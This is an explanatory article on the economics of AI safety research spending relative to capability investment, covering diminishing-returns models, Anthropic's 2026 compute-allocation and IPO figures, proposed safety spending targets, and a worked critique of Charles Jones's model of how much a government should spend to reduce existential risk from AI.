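# Returns to AI safety research spending relative to capability investment

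## What the comparison is and how returns are measured

The return to AI safety research is the reduction in harm that comes from devoting extra money, staff or computing power to making AI systems safe. The return to capability investment is what the same resources achieve when they go into making the systems more capable. Developers choose between the two whenever they divide a budget, and so do the governments and charitable funders who decide whether to pay for safety work that developers leave undone. Capability receives far more of the money, but that doesn't settle whether the next dollar would do more good on the safety side. Answering that question takes fairly simple economics and several estimates that nobody can yet check.

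### Two kinds of work that overlap

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) defines capability research as training more powerful models and trying out improved methods, and safety research as work that lowers the chance that the resulting models do damage. Both need the same chips that are used to serve customers, so compute (chips and the time to run them) used for safety neither earns revenue nor advances the technology.

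Ordinary AI research shows what a system can do and usually aims at good average performance. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety research has to show that nobody can push a system into certain behaviour, even by trying hard. If a model passes 99.9 percent of a safety test, the interesting cases are the remaining 0.1 percent. This makes progress in safety harder to measure.

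Much work is both safety and capability research. A model that follows instructions more faithfully does fewer things its users don't want, and it also sells better. Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of a model, may expose a hidden fault or suggest a better design. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, and it reserves the term "differential safety progress" for improvements that help safety disproportionately.

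The idea behind that term appeared earlier in Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which argued that a ban on a commercially attractive technology would probably fail, but that people can still influence the speed and order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, this means developing vaccines and antiviral drugs ahead of biological weapons. The EA Forum's *Differential progress* covers a broader version of the idea that includes risk-reducing progress of every kind. Bostrom thought an early superintelligence desirable despite its dangers, because it could help with other threats, so he did not count all AI capability among the technologies to slow.

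For a funder, how much of a project's money ends up advancing capability matters more than whether the project is labeled as safety research. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that pays only for projects whose measured correlation with capability stays below a set limit. In its simplified model, more spillover into capability is tolerable when deployment is far off, and less when much safety work remains.

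### Average, marginal and logarithmic returns

The average return is everything a field has achieved divided by everything it has spent. The marginal return is what the next unit of spending achieves, and it is the one that matters when deciding whether to spend that unit. The two can differ because a field's record may not show how much is left to find or how close the next result is. Research that nobody funds today often gets done later anyway, so funding it now should get credit only for the time gained. For safety work, that time can be worth a great deal if the result would otherwise arrive after the system that needed it.

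Marginal returns usually fall as spending grows, because people tend to take the best opportunities first. However, according to the EA Forum's entry on diminishing returns, Michael Dickens thinks no such decline is detectable in work on catastrophic risk.

Those who do expect a decline often assume that it is logarithmic, which means that each doubling of resources brings the same benefit. The usual source for the assumption is a series of essays by Owen Cotton-Barratt, written at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. In Cotton-Barratt's opening essay there is a single problem, which yields nothing until total spending reaches some threshold and is then completely solved. Nobody knows the threshold, even to within a factor of ten. A reasonable first guess therefore spreads the probability evenly across orders of magnitude, from a lowest plausible cost a to a highest plausible cost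 b. The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is

ln(z/a) / ln(b/a),

and the chance that the next unit brings success, judged before work begins, is

1 / (z × ln(b/a)).

If a is $1 million and b is $1 billion, each doubling of spending adds about ten percentage points to the chance of success, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $250 million to $500 million. The next million adds about 1.4 percentage points when total spending is $10 million, and a tenth of that at $100 million. If the first $10 million has failed, the cheap solutions are ruled out and the next million adds about 2.2 percentage points, but this figure still falls as spending grows over most of the range.

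Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, extended the claim to whole fields. Its companion essay on the theory assumes that a field contains many separate problems, that their difficulties are spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude, and that hard problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones. If researchers solve the easy ones first, each tenfold step up in difficulty holds about as many problems, and as much benefit, as the step before, at ten times the cost. The argument fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others, because returns then come in a jump. Some people think of alignment this way, and for them the single-problem version is the better guide.

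The evidence for the law is suggestive. Nicholas Rescher had already inferred it in 1978 after observing that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially, which is the pattern logarithmic returns would produce. Cotton-Barratt adds that approvals of new drugs in the United States grew roughly linearly despite exponentially rising resources, though he grants that other causes may be at work. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted first-rate contributors against all contributors and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in young ones. AI safety is a young field, so the logarithmic law may fit it less well.

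### What a lopsided ratio shows

If spending x on a field produces value k ln(x), where k is a constant that differs between fields, then the marginal value of spending is k/x. If safety has 1 unit of spending and capability has 100, the marginal value is k(safety) for safety and k(capability)/100 for capability. These are equal when capability's k is 100 times safety's. If the ratio is lower, an extra dollar produces more value in safety.

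The strength of this argument for safety depends on k, which measures what a given percentage increase in a field's resources achieves. The spending ratio does not directly measure k. A well-informed funder who believed that capability's k was 100 times larger would split a budget exactly 100 to 1 in capability's favor, so the observed ratio is what one would see if the allocation were already right.

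*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a post on the EA Forum, analyzes the general case using the same logarithmic curve. If other funders choose at random, poorly funded causes offer higher marginal returns. If they share one's values and choose well, they move money until every funded cause is equally good at the margin, and low funding no longer indicates higher marginal returns. Between these extremes, other funders may know something about which causes are effective, so low funding may be evidence that k is low. The post recommends looking for causes that are short of money for reasons unrelated to their impact.

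The factor of 100 also depends on the shape of the returns curve. If both fields followed Wagner-Döbler's square-root pattern, value would be k√x, the next unit would yield k/(2√x), and capability's k would have to be only 10 times safety's for the two to break even. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* reports that the charitable funder Open Philanthropy treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 modelled the returns of the charity evaluator GiveWell with a flatter curve, on which marginal value falls in proportion to 1/x^0.375. At a spending ratio of 100 to 1, that curve gives a break-even factor of about 5.6.

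### Minimum scale and scarce researchers

Some work achieves nothing below a certain size. An experiment on a large model may need a whole cluster of chips, and half a cluster is no use. Cotton-Barratt notes that returns stop being logarithmic when a problem includes a large, predictable block of work that somebody has to do regardless.

Suppose safety research produces nothing until spending reaches 10 units, and k ln(x/10) after that. At 1 unit, the next dollar yields nothing, so capability has the higher return however small its k. It is better here to compare a larger block of spending, such as 19 units, which would take safety from 1 to 20 or capability from 100 to 119. Safety gains k ln(2), about 0.69k, and capability gains k ln(1.19), about 0.17k, so safety gains more unless capability's k is about four times larger. Without the minimum scale, capability's k would have to be about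 17 times larger. A small donor and a government could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same field, unless the small donor can count on others to fund the rest of the block.

A shortage of staff also lowers the return, because extra money for safety may raise the pay of people who already work there, or move them between employers, without adding much research. If only a tenth of each extra dollar becomes additional work this year, safety's next unit yields 0.1k, and the break-even factor in the original logarithmic example drops from 100 to 10. The rest of the money can still be useful. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017) points out that an organisation with no room to expand its main programme can hold money in reserve or use it to build capacity, so returns fall gradually instead of stopping abruptly.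 The argument for reserves assumes that next year's work will be about as useful as this year's, which is doubtful if dangerous systems arrive before new researchers finish their training. Capability research competes for many of the same people, but it can also spend money directly on chips. How far safety research can do the same varies by project.

### Private and social return

One reason a high-impact field might be short of money is that the benefits go to people who do not pay for it. Economists call the payer's own gain the private return and the gain to everyone affected the social return. The gap is large for research and development because ideas spill over to other firms. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, studied American firms, using changes in tax incentives to isolate cause and effect, and estimated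 that the gross social return was at least twice the private return. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015 and found that the ratio of marginal social to marginal private returns had risen from about 3 to about 4.

Capability research is also research and development and has spillovers of its own, so these figures alone do not favour safety. Safety would be favoured if the gap between social and private returns were wider for safety than for capability. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives reasons to expect too little safety research from AI companies: it has high upfront fixed costs, rivals share in much of the benefit, and a race for market share pulls investment elsewhere. Whether safety spending returns more to society still depends on how wide the gap is. Suppose a firm earns $1.50 from a capability dollar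 and $0.50 from a safety dollar, and society gets twice the firm's gain from capability. The safety dollar must then return $3.00 to society, six times the firm's gain, to match the capability dollar. The social return to capability can also fall below the private return if the extra capability exposes outsiders to harm for which the firm never pays.

### The problem of a common unit

These calculations all assume that the two k's are in the same unit. In practice, the return on capability investment is output or revenue, which accountants can record, while the return on safety research is a lower probability of harm. Comparing them requires converting the returns to a common unit. For a catastrophic loss, the expected benefit of safety research is the chance of the loss without the research, multiplied by the value of what would be lost and by the fraction of that chance the research removes.

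Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a loss worth $100 trillion, and $1 billion of research removes one hundredth of that chance. The expected benefit is $10 billion, or $10 for each dollar spent. If the starting chance is instead 0.1 percent and the research removes one thousandth of it, the expected benefit falls to $100 million, or 10 cents for each dollar spent. Reducing each input by a factor of ten, which is well within the range of informed disagreement about AI, is enough to make the research cost more than its expected benefit.

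*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) derives a formula for the expected social benefit of a research dollar. The formula closely resembles a scheme that charitable funders use, which multiplies the good done by solving one percent of a problem, the percentage of the problem solved by a one percent increase in resources, and the percentage by which one more dollar increases resources. Only the last of these follows directly from spending data. A full comparison would also subtract any added risk from the benefit of a dollar spent on capabilities.

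### Defenders and attackers

Some of the harm that safety research tries to prevent comes from people who deliberately misuse AI systems and adapt to safeguards. A safeguard against them is worth only as much as it costs them to get around, so assessing it requires comparing the defender's spending with the attacker's. Bostrom remarked that advances which help offence and defence equally are neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes them and so extends its lead.

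This comparison uses the cost-exchange ratio, a measure from missile defence. Surf Wiki's *Cost-exchange ratio* defines it as the attacker's extra cost of getting one more warhead through, divided by the defender's extra cost of offsetting it. If one new interceptor stops one new missile and they cost the same, the ratio is 1:1. For an AI safeguard, the numerator is the extra money, compute or skilled time that an attacker needs to achieve the same result. If an additional $1 million of protection costs attackers another $3 million, the ratio is 3. Any ratio above 1 favours the defender at the margin.

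In the 1980s the American ambassador Paul Nitze judged the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile-defence programme, partly by whether it was "cost effective at the margin". Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, objects that this test should not outweigh the question of what the defence is worth to the country that builds it. The same objection applies to AI. A developer who spends $10 million to make an attack $2 million more expensive has a ratio of only 0.2, yet the money may be well spent if the attack would do enormous damage and the would-be attackers have less than $2 million. But a safeguard with a ratio of 3 can be worthless if the attacker has a cheaper way in that it does not cover.

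## Anthropic's compute accounts and the wider spending totals

A funder needs accounts from the companies that train the largest models to see how unevenly spending is split between safety and capability. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an estimate of the share of its research compute that goes to safety. In October, it filed the accounts that a company must publish before selling shares to the public in the United States. The September estimate gives only percentages, and the October filing gives dollar amounts for total compute and for serving customers, so estimating Anthropic's spending on safety compute requires combining the two.

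### What the 6 and 12 percent cover

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces three measurements: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. The safety figures come from the compute measurement. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts safety at about 6 percent of the compute used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, and at about 12 percent of the compute behind AI-driven research. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability and evaluation as examples of safety work.

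News outlets disagree about what the 12 percent figure measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) treats it as AI-driven work's share of research compute. Business Today, Infobae and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* report it as safety's share of AI-driven research, which is probably right.

On that reading, AI-driven work can't have used more than half of all research compute, because 12 percent of any larger share would exceed the 6 percent of the total that went to safety. If it used a quarter, about 4 percent of the remaining compute went to safety. Whatever the exact split, AI-driven work made up about twice as large a share of safety compute as of capability compute, perhaps because a few big training runs account for much of the capability compute.

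In the Bloomberg story *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary also gave the figures a misleading name, writing that 6 to 12 percent of computing resources went to "safety monitoring". Anthropic's page reports agent oversight and compute allocation separately, and the percentages are for compute allocation. The 6 percent covers alignment and interpretability research as well as monitoring agents. On oversight, Mint reports that software checks every action an agent takes on Anthropic's most-used internal platform before the action goes ahead, and that in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000.

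A harder problem is how to label work that serves both safety and capability. Business Today reports that Anthropic calls its estimates conservative, which suggests that the true safety share is more likely to be above 6 percent than below it. How far above depends on the amount of mixed work. Suppose 6 percent of research compute goes to work that is plainly about safety and another 10 percent to work that helps safety and capability equally. The safety share is then 6 percent if all the mixed work counts as capability, 11 percent if it is divided evenly, and 16 percent if it all counts as safety.

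Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, give a good reason to count doubtful cases as capability when the figures will be used to enforce a limit. A company that faces a cap on capability compute can gain by redescribing its work. They recommend this rule while accepting that it will count some harmless work as capability. The rule can also distort estimates of returns. If a field's results come from 16 units of compute and the accounts show only 6, each unit appears to have achieved more than it did.

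One week is also a small sample. If Anthropic used 100 units of research compute in the July week, 6 of them for safety, and a training run added 50 units the next week, the safety share would fall to 4 percent even if safety work stayed the same. A round of testing before a model's release would raise the share. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, which would show how much they vary.

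Compute is also only part of what safety research costs. Anthropic acknowledges that some of this research relies more on human expertise than on chips, so safety's share of the research budget could be well above 6 percent. Epoch AI's figures for 2025, discussed below, put Anthropic's spending at $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else apart from compute. If safety took 6 percent of the first sum and a quarter of the second, a share invented for illustration, it would account for 14 percent of the combined $7 billion. The $2.9 billion also includes people who do no research.

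These are all the company's own estimates. Anthropic says it will let evaluators from several outside organisations check measurements of this kind. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that an auditor must establish both that the compute they can see does what the company claims and that the company has no other compute. A laboratory could report its safety share accurately for the chips an auditor can see and still do capability work on others. Even if the auditor could see every chip, they would have to tell safety research from capability research, which *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* describes as harder than detecting the compute.

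### Dollar amounts from the share registration

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* takes its compute figures from the Form S-1 registration statement that Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, of which at most $2.38 billion (27 percent) went to serving paying customers. In the first half of 2025, it spent $2.33 billion, of which at most $1.02 billion (44 percent) went to serving paying customers.

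In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan also arrives at 73 percent for 2026 and infers that extra safety compute should come out of capability research. But the compute that doesn't serve paying customers includes, besides research, free access to Claude, which Tom's Hardware estimates at up to $640 million for the half-year, and Anthropic's own everyday use of its models. Subtracting free access leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent of the bill, for training, research and internal use. If 6 percent of that is safety work, capability's share of the bill could be as low as 62 percent, slightly under the 64 percent at which Gan's conclusion changes.

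*Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on compute and infrastructure at $7.33 billion, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI companies' spending, had earlier estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference, which means running finished models for users. That total of $6.8 billion was about 7 percent too low. If the inference figure is nonetheless correct, roughly 63 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to something other than serving paying customers. That share was even higher in early 2026, although revenue in the first half of the year was 14 times that of a year earlier.

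The filing also allows a rough estimate of the revenue Anthropic gives up when it reserves chips for safety research. The company shares its compute across all uses and reports that customers want more than it can supply, so chips now used for safety research could earn money instead. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, or about $6.80 in revenue for each dollar spent on serving. A year earlier the figure was about $1.14. These are averages, and the next dollar of serving capacity might bring in less. Still, the private cost of keeping chips away from customers appears to have risen several times over in a year. It has risen just as much for capability research, which uses the same chips but can be expected to earn back some of the money through better products.

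Sources disagree on the period covered by Anthropic's widely reported $518 billion in planned spending on cloud, computing and infrastructure. The Korea Times says it is the coming year, while IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report of the same day that says it is a decade, with about 80 percent of the sum payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. A decade is far more plausible because Anthropic's compute bill for six months was $9 billion. Dividing a year's safety spending by a decade of commitments would make the safety share look about ten times too small.

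### Other developers

Epoch AI has similar breakdowns for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The last column below shows research compute as a share of research plus inference compute.

| Company and period | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4,100 million | $2,700 million | 60% |
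| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The table has no figures for safety, but it shows why the choice of denominator matters when comparing companies. If each company devoted 6 percent of its research compute to safety, safety's share of research and inference compute combined would be 3.6 percent at Anthropic, 4.7 percent at MiniMax and 5.7 percent at Z.ai. Z.ai would look the most committed to safety only because it used the smallest share of its compute to serve users.

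Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Both figures are totals that don't separate out spending on research, let alone safety.

### One estimate and three denominators

If 6 percent, the figure from July, is applied to the $5.93 billion that Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use, safety compute comes to about $360 million for the first half of 2026. This estimate depends on the July week being typical of the previous six months and on the $5.93 billion covering roughly the same activities as the compute Anthropic labelled. If free access cost nothing, the research total would be larger and the estimate would rise to about $390 million.

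The widest denominator is the whole industry's spending on chips and data centres. Epoch AI expects this to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or about $500 billion for half a year. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. If the whole industry did the same, the 2025 total would have been near $600 billion.

| Denominator, first half of 2026 | Amount | Anthropic's safety compute as a share |
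|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training, research and internal use | $5.93 billion | 6% |
| All of Anthropic's compute | $8.95 billion | 4% |
| AI capital spending, all companies | about $500 billion | 0.07% |

The last row understates the industry's effort because it compares one company's safety work with everyone's investment. If OpenAI also gave 4 percent of its compute to safety, that would be $2 billion in 2026. If Anthropic spent as much on safety compute in the second half of the year as in the first, the two companies would together spend about $2.7 billion, or 0.27 percent of $1 trillion. Other developers' spending would add to that.

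Capital spending would be an awkward comparison even with every developer included. Epoch AI thinks the five developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to uses such as recommender systems and smaller developers' models. Capital spending also buys equipment that will run for years, whereas Anthropic mostly rents its chips and pays as it uses them. The first denominator is the most useful of the three for studying how laboratories divide their research effort. The second is better for comparing safety with everything else a laboratory could do with its chips, including serving customers.

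On the logarithmic curve described earlier, capability's k would have to be about 16 times safety's to break even if the comparison uses Anthropic's research compute, and about 370 times if it uses industry capital spending, counting OpenAI's assumed contribution. Neither ratio is an estimate of the actual k values.

Charitable foundations and government institutes also fund safety research, but much of their money pays for people, so compute accounts don't include it. Outside funders would have to spend $1 billion a year to add a tenth of a percentage point to safety's share of $1 trillion. That is more than the roughly $700 million that Anthropic's safety compute would cost in 2026 on the estimate above. Outside funding can look negligible beside the industry's investment and still be large beside existing safety work, and the second comparison matters more for the marginal return.

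### Proposed targets

OpenAI made the best-known commitment in 2023, when it pledged to spend 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The pledge covered a fixed amount of compute, but OpenAI's total grew quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A fifth of the first figure is 20,000 chips, or about 1.2 percent of the second. The pledge may have covered more, since "secured" could include chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the work in May 2024.

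*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* recounts that in 2024 Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. This target grows with the budget and covers salaries as well as chips. Because it also includes ethical use, a company could meet it partly with work that Anthropic's 6 percent leaves out.

The 2025 figures are $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.9 billion for everything apart from compute. If 6 percent of the research compute went to safety, about 72 percent of the other spending would also have to go to safety for the combined share to reach the target of a third. The $2.9 billion also has to cover sales, administration and capability researchers, so Anthropic could hardly reach a third without shifting compute to safety as well.

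A laboratory can raise safety's share of research compute by expanding safety research or by shrinking capability research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a limit on capability compute and illustrates it with a hypothetical laboratory that gives 64 percent of its compute to capability research and 4 percent to other research, including safety. Other research is therefore about 6 percent of research compute, close to Anthropic's figure. After the reallocation, capability research gets 19 percent of the laboratory's compute and other research gets 11 percent, with most of the freed compute going to customers. Other research then makes up 37 percent of research compute, enough to pass the one-third mark if all of it counts as safety, although the compute it receives has less than tripled. If capability research had stayed at 64 percent, other research would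 have needed 32 percent of the laboratory's compute, eight times its starting level, to reach a third.

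## Charles Jones's estimate of what a government should spend

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth, estimated how much AI safety is worth to the public, using the value that American agencies put on a life when they set road-safety and pollution rules. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he concludes that in most of the cases he considers, the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone, even if nobody cares about future generations.

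Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1 percent of American GDP at more than $310 billion. By comparison, the federal centre that assesses new AI systems receives $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Jones wrote the paper before going on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, a move disclosed in Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*

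### The short calculation

American agencies value a life at about $10 million. Economists call this the value of a statistical life, because it describes what people will pay for small reductions in the risk of death. At $10 million, a person would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, and $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance, which is more than annual GDP per person of about $85,000.

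The $100,000 is a single sum that protects all of a person's remaining years. If the danger falls within the next two decades, people can spread the payment over that time, which comes to about 5 percent of GDP a year. This is the most they should pay to remove the whole risk, and they should pay less if the spending removes only part of it.

Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Americans cut back their economic activity in response, and the country lost nearly 4 percent of GDP. If a 0.3 percent risk justified a loss of that size, an AI risk at least as large might justify a similar one. Jones gives the comparison limited weight because the pandemic was short and nobody showed that 4 percent was the right amount. In an earlier paper, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow assumed a mortality rate of 0.44 percent and found that people would have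 given up 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether. The actual loss of 4 percent only reduced the danger, since 1.3 million Americans still died.

### The model

To account for how well spending works, Jones builds a model with one person who stands for the whole population. This person has an income y and divides it between consumption, c, and safety spending, x. At the end of a period lasting T years, AI either kills everyone, with probability δ(x), or never threatens them again. The person chooses x to maximise

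u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) β V, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, V is the value of the life that follows if the catastrophe doesn't happen, and β is a discount factor that makes the future count slightly less than the present. In the model, AI arrives whatever the person does. Safety spending comes out of consumption, so the model compares safety with everything else people could buy, not directly with capability investment.

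The best level of spending satisfies

u′(c) = −δ′(x) β V.

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. If the right side is larger, the person should spend more on safety. Jones rewrites the condition using s, the share of income that goes to safety:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × (value of remaining life, in years of consumption).

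The term η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. Jones thinks 0.01 is a cautious value. He sets δ at 1 percent. He sets the last term at 180 because $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying the three terms gives the share of GDP that the country should spend on safety, which is about 1.8 percent on these figures.

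A fuller answer needs a function that links spending to risk, because both η and δ change as spending rises. Jones assumes

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ e^(−αNx).

Without safety spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it. N people each pay x, and α measures how effective their money is. Jones sets α using a more intuitive number, ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent its entire GDP on safety for one year. Spending a share s of GDP for T years multiplies the removable risk by (1 − ξ)^(sT).

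### The baseline case

In the baseline, the period lasts ten years and the starting risk is 1 percent, half of which can be removed. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, cutting the total from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Spending a second year's GDP would bring it to 0.625 percent.

Jones takes the $10 million to be the value of life for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. After ten years, 30 remain, which reduces the value to $7.5 million, or about 135 years of consumption. Discounting by 1 percent a year over those ten years lowers this to 122 years of consumption. Jones also assumes that giving up a dollar hurts more as consumption falls, and hurts four times as much when consumption is half its original level.

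With these numbers the condition for the optimum becomes

e^(6.93s) = 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 × (1 − s)² ≈ 4.23 × (1 − s)².

The 6.93 is ten years multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2. At s = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is 4.23, so the first dollar is well worth spending. At 10 percent of GDP the two sides are 2.0 and 3.4. At 20 percent they are 4.0 and 2.7, so spending is too high. The two sides are equal at 15.8 percent, Jones's baseline result. Ten years of spending at that rate totals 1.58 years of GDP, removes two-thirds of the removable risk, and leaves a 0.67 percent chance of extinction.

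### How the optimum changes

Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
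| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Life valued at $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Period of 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Period of 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best share rises and then falls as research becomes more effective. It more than doubles when ξ goes from 20 to 50 percent, because each dollar achieves more. At 80 percent the share is lower again, because a smaller budget is enough to remove most of the risk that can be removed. In the last row, the calculation also includes one future generation, the same size as the present one, and values each member's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This triples the value of avoiding extinction but doesn't quite double the best share.

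In some cases the best amount to spend is zero. Jones's approximate test multiplies ξ by T and by what people would pay, in years of GDP, to remove all the removable risk. If the product is below 1, even the first dollar isn't worth spending. The baseline product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If research were a fifth as effective, or a fifth as much of the risk were removable, the product would be 0.6 and the country should spend nothing. It should also spend nothing if the starting risk is 0.1 percent.

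Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random. The starting risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from 0 to 100 percent, ξ from 0 to 99 percent, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million and the period from 5 to 20 years. On average, the best share was 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. Counting one future generation raised the average to 18.4 percent and reduced the runs with zero spending to 15.0 percent. Allowing a starting risk of up to 10 percent, with no weight on the future, raised the average to 20.7 percent and reduced the runs with zero spending to 12.8 percent.

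The simulations draw every value in a range with equal probability, which is a generous assumption for ξ because it implies only about a one in ten chance that spending a whole year's GDP would remove less than 10 percent of the removable risk. If the probability were instead spread evenly across orders of magnitude from 0.01 percent upwards, as in Cotton-Barratt's treatment of problems of unknown difficulty, that chance would be about three in four.

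### The cost of ten years of spending

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the short calculation at the start of the paper. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person and lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At the paper's value of $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, or about a quarter of the cost.

The mismatch appears to come from the units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption, but it compares the benefit of ten years of safety spending with the cost of only one. Jones divides by the number of years in the short calculation. Dividing the right side of the model's condition by T in the same way lowers the baseline value from 4.23 to 0.42. The first dollar then buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero.

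Jones restates the baseline in slides from August 2025, where spending a year's GDP again reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. That reduction is worth at most $25,000 a person, while a year's GDP is $85,000 a person.

With this correction, the best share falls to zero in every case in the table except the one that counts a future generation, where it is about 2.7 percent. The simulations use the same equation, so their averages are too high as well. The cautious estimate of 1.8 percent would fall to 0.18 percent for a ten-year period, or roughly $50 billion a year.

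Large spending can still be justified if the risk is higher. For a ten-year period, the corrected model gives the same answer as the original when the risk is ten times higher. It recommends spending 8.3 percent of GDP when the starting risk is 5 percent, and 15.8 percent when it is 10 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. His conclusion therefore still holds for those who accept the survey's figures, but at his own baseline of 1 percent, it holds only if research is more effective than he assumes.

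Lashkari quotes critics who distrust that survey in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. One of them, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, complains that it focuses on how much people should worry and neglects careful analysis of the risks.

### How effective the money would be

Jones assumes a baseline of one half for ξ without having measured it, and that value describes a programme that costs about $30 trillion. Governments are choosing among far smaller programmes, so they need to know what the first few billion dollars would achieve.

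The exponential function implies a rather pessimistic answer to that question. In the baseline, $100 billion removes about 0.2 percent of the removable risk. If a few good ideas are cheap to find, the first $100 billion could do much more, as in the logarithmic curve described earlier, even if halving the risk would still take $30 trillion. But research could also need a minimum scale before it achieves anything, and then the exponential function would overstate what small programmes achieve.

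Jones's slides end with a more modest claim than the paper's, that spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or $100 billion, is straightforward to justify. With the lives of 340 million Americans valued at $10 million each, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.003 percentage points, or 0.3 percent of a 1 percent risk. The required reduction is small, but no experiment shows that research would achieve it.

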